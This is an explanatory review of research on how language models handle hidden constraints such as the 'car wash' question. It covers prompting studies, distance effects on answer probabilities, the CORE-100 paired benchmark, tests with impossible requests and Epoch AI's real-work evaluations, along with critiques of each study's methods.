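The role was an expert adviser. The facts were that the user, Sarah, was at home and her 2022 Honda Civic was in the driveway. The order of reasoning was STAR, a technique for answering interview questions by describing the situation, task, action and result in turn. The background mentioned that the car needed washing after a road trip.

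The scores of 30% and 85% represent 6 and 17 correct answers, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The last three rows differ by only one or two answers each, so they don't show that the facts and background added anything once the model followed the STAR order.

STAR's "task" step seems to have made the difference. In all 17 correct answers with the role and STAR, the model described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described a task for the person. STAR made the model write down the purpose of the trip before recommending anything, though it added no new facts. Sarah's profile included the car's location but not the need to move it.

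Sonnet 4.5 had evidently stored the missing fact. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected its answer in 95% of the trials with no added context and in every trial where the prompt added only a role. Jo's question is a strong hint, so these corrections show that the model could recognise the fact with help, not that it would have worked it out alone.

In a second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same ten-line role and STAR prompt to the newer Sonnet 4.6. The model answered correctly in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a repeat. The same four steps were much less effective inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from a program that coaches people for job interviews. With that prompt, the model scored 0% with one candidate's profile and 30% with another's.

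Jo attributes the drop to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to answer before reasoning. One reply fits this explanation well. It first recommended walking, then went through the four steps and correctly noted that the car had to be there. However, the longer prompt also told the model to speak as a job candidate and contained many other rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of answering first. None of the three conditions gave Sonnet 4.6 the question alone, so it is unclear how much of the 100% came from STAR.

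Both studies also tested only a question whose correct answer is always to drive, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for every trip would have scored 100% too.

### How distance changes the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked more closely at what determines the answer. They used seven models with public weights and measured each one's preference before it wrote anything:

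s = log p(walk | prompt) − log p(drive | prompt)

A positive score means that "walk" is more probable than "drive", and a score of 5 means it is about 150 times as probable. The researchers varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is nearby.

If the need for the car settled the matter, the car wash score would be below zero at every distance. Instead, it fell with distance much as the coffee score did, but from a lower starting point. Li and colleagues describe the relation as

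s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

where d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant shift, which averaged between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model.

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | Coffee: first distance favouring driving | Car wash: first distance favouring driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
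| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Six of the seven models favoured walking at 100 metres, no matter how the researchers worded the question. All six favoured driving once the car wash was far enough away, so a correct answer at five kilometres is weak evidence that the model took the car into account.

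GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash even at 10 metres, but its score still fell with distance. Its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, and a small shift was enough to reverse it. In Wunderlich's test, which required written reasoning, the same model recommended driving only once in ten tries.

The shift is less constant than the formula suggests. For Qwen3-8B it was −8.8 at 10 metres but averaged −4.9 over all distances. The two curves correlated at 0.80 to 0.97, but a curve half as steep as another can still correlate with it perfectly. The need for the car may therefore have weakened the effect of distance as well as lowering the score, but either way it did not override that effect.

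The researchers also replaced the distance with a blank, with a vaguer phrase such as "not far from my home", or with 100 kilometres. Each change moved all seven models towards driving. Similar changes to the purpose of the trip mostly had smaller effects, and not always in the expected direction. The number had misled the models, much as irrelevant sentences do in arithmetic problems. The strength of this effect is uncertain because the result depended heavily on the replacement, and a move towards driving did not always change the answer.

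### Pairs of questions that differ in one fact

Suppose the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card instead. They don't need the car there, so walking is the better choice. A model that recommends driving in both cases gets the original question right without considering the purpose of the trip.

Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 paired tests in which one small edit removes the hidden constraint. In one pair, the edit changes a couch, which is too heavy to carry, into a lamp. Five people judged each version, and none of them saw both versions of the same scenario. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action for each version and those actions differed. Call the action that satisfies the constraint the cautious choice. The measure is

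S = P(cautious choice when the constraint holds) − P(same choice when it does not)

A perfect score is 1. A model that always makes the cautious choice scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that never makes it also scores 0. The table shows eight of the ten models tested. Each model answered every question seven times.

| Test-taker | Cautious choice, constraint holds | Cautious choice, constraint removed | S |
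|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model with a perfect score when the constraint held, but it came fourth on S because it often applied constraints that had been removed. All ten models made that mistake more often than they missed a real constraint. A test with only the original kind of question, where the constraint holds, therefore makes all ten look better than they are.

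DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the human raters is too small to mean much, since its 95% interval (0.82 to 0.92) includes the human score, as do the intervals of the next three models. The human score is probably too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the pairs.

S also weights the two errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking to a car wash without the car wastes the whole trip. If a missed constraint carries a penalty of 10 and needless caution a penalty of 1, the average penalties for the two versions add up to 0.18 for Opus 4.6 and 0.48 for DeepSeek R1, although R1 has the higher S. A user might reasonably prefer Opus, even if R1's choices depend more on whether the constraint is present.

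### Whether the failure is a narrow one

The paired tests largely support the view that models handle most hidden constraints well and that the car wash is an unusual case. In 84 of the pairs, the constraint is of another kind: the user lacks the means to do the job, a precondition fails, a business does not offer the service, or a step or opening time gets in the way. When such a constraint held, the ten models together chose correctly in 92% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the kind.

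The other 16 pairs involve something that must be present at the destination, such as the car at a car wash. Models averaged 73% on these, but scores varied widely. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right, while GPT-5.4 scored 47% and Llama 4 Scout 28%. When the user wanted new tyres put on a car at a shop across the street, models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. In earlier tests by Li and colleagues, which used 14 models and less closely matched questions, this kind of constraint was again the hardest. Models averaged 61.5% on it, compared with 82–93% on the other kinds.

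The results with the constraint removed weaken this reply somewhat. The models still made the cautious choice in 19–28% of cases for every kind of constraint, so their average S was only 0.72 to 0.78 on the 84 pairs where they had seemed almost perfect, compared with 0.54 on the 16 pairs about presence. Part of their success on the 84 pairs came from a general preference for the cautious option.

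In the same experiment, some prompts included a clause stating the hidden condition, such as that the couch was far too heavy to carry. These clauses raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. Clauses of similar length about something irrelevant, such as the couch's grey fabric cover, changed accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points in any model.

The fabric cover and the short distance were both irrelevant details, but only the distance did harm, perhaps because it favours walking while the cover favours neither option. The helpful clauses also went further than the facts in Jo's prompt by including what made one option impractical. Sarah's profile left the model to work out why the car's location mattered.

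### Instructions to think about the goal

Li and colleagues planned twelve tests of whether instructions improve S, using three instructions with each of four models. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into steps or resources. The only clear improvement came from having DeepSeek R1 break down the goal, which raised its S by 0.041. S fell in six of the twelve tests, though most of these changes could be due to chance.

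Listing conditions lowered GPT-5.4's S by 0.044, almost entirely because the model more often made an unnecessarily cautious choice. Testing only the questions with a constraint would have missed this. Another instruction, outside the twelve planned tests, told the models to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's S then fell from 0.84 to 0.53, as the model began to apply constraints that the edited questions did not contain.

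The result for breaking down a goal doesn't necessarily conflict with Sonnet 4.5's result, where the similar "task" step seemed so effective. The four models here already chose correctly 87–100% of the time when the constraint held, so a reminder of the goal had few errors to correct, whereas Sonnet 4.5 started from 0% on Jo's single question. The twelve tests also used only one wording of each instruction, and a different wording might work better.

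Extra context could also mislead a grader. The researchers had GPT-5.4 mark 480 answers, already knowing which choice each answer made. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, all its marks were right. When they also described the constraint that the pair was designed to test, it marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to versions where that constraint no longer applied.

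### Later models and impossible requests

The paired tests used model versions from July 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. Opper's website, where models answer users' questions, provides some evidence on models outside that group. An undated page there, *AI Roundtable Poll*, records Claude Opus 4.8 recommending driving because the car has to be at the car wash. This is a single answer, and the question was famous by then, so the model may have learned the answer in training. In a larger poll on the site, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models chose to walk and 12 chose to drive. That poll included small models such as GPT-5.4 Mini, so its totals don't show what the strongest models can do.

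Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for a related weakness. They call it salience bias, the tendency to work with conspicuous details, such as numbers, before checking whether the task is possible. Each of their 1,145 requests relies on something impossible, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water, carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and not produce a plan or calculation that ignored it.

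Opus 4.7 passed 54.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 45.5%, while eight of the twelve models scored below 30%. The more numbers a request contained, the less often the models passed. The researchers had kept requests that a strong model failed and rewritten those it passed too easily. The scores therefore compare models on difficult cases and do not estimate how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use.

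Some answers identified the problem but still gave the user a plan. 44% of GLM-5.1's answers did this. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the relevant fact again, without the task. Each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. They conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but the original request suppresses it.

That conclusion is broader than the test supports. The test covered only cases where the model's answer had already mentioned the problem, which showed that the model had the relevant knowledge. For DeepSeek R1, these cases made up 16% of all answers, while another 60% failed in other ways. Asking again about the 16% does not show whether R1 had the right knowledge in the other failures.

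When researchers told two models to check first whether a request was possible, both models' pass rates rose substantially. But every request in the benchmark was impossible, so the experiment cannot show whether the instruction also makes models reject sensible requests. Paired tests are designed to find that kind of mistake.

### Knowing a fact and using it at work

The car wash question became popular partly because it seems to show that language models have no general grasp of the world. It shows very little if such a grasp only means having learned the relevant facts, since Sonnet 4.5 had learned that the car had to be at the car wash and corrected its answer when asked. But if a general grasp also means using a fact whenever it matters, without a reminder, the results are evidence that many of these models lack it, even though earlier models had predicted neuroscience results better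 than specialists.

A neuroscience abstract gives the background and method, which both help to identify the likely result, whereas the car wash question doesn't mention that the car must be at the car wash, and gives a short distance that favours the wrong answer, walking. Perhaps people also rarely write down that the car must be there, because everyone knows it, but often write that a short distance is easy to walk. None of the experiments compared how often the two ideas appear in training data.

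A test of real work gives a broader picture of how well models use what they know. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports November results for six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

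Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that an earlier round in October used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that this is the share of requirements met, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

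GPT-6 Astra made a mistake similar to the car wash error in a pilot experiment where it had to test other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It had overlooked the unstated condition that a model needs enough tokens to reply.

Most of the work at Epoch did not test for hidden constraints, so the scores don't measure how often models make this kind of mistake. No model passed any task, but that result depends partly on which tasks Hong and colleagues kept. They had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.
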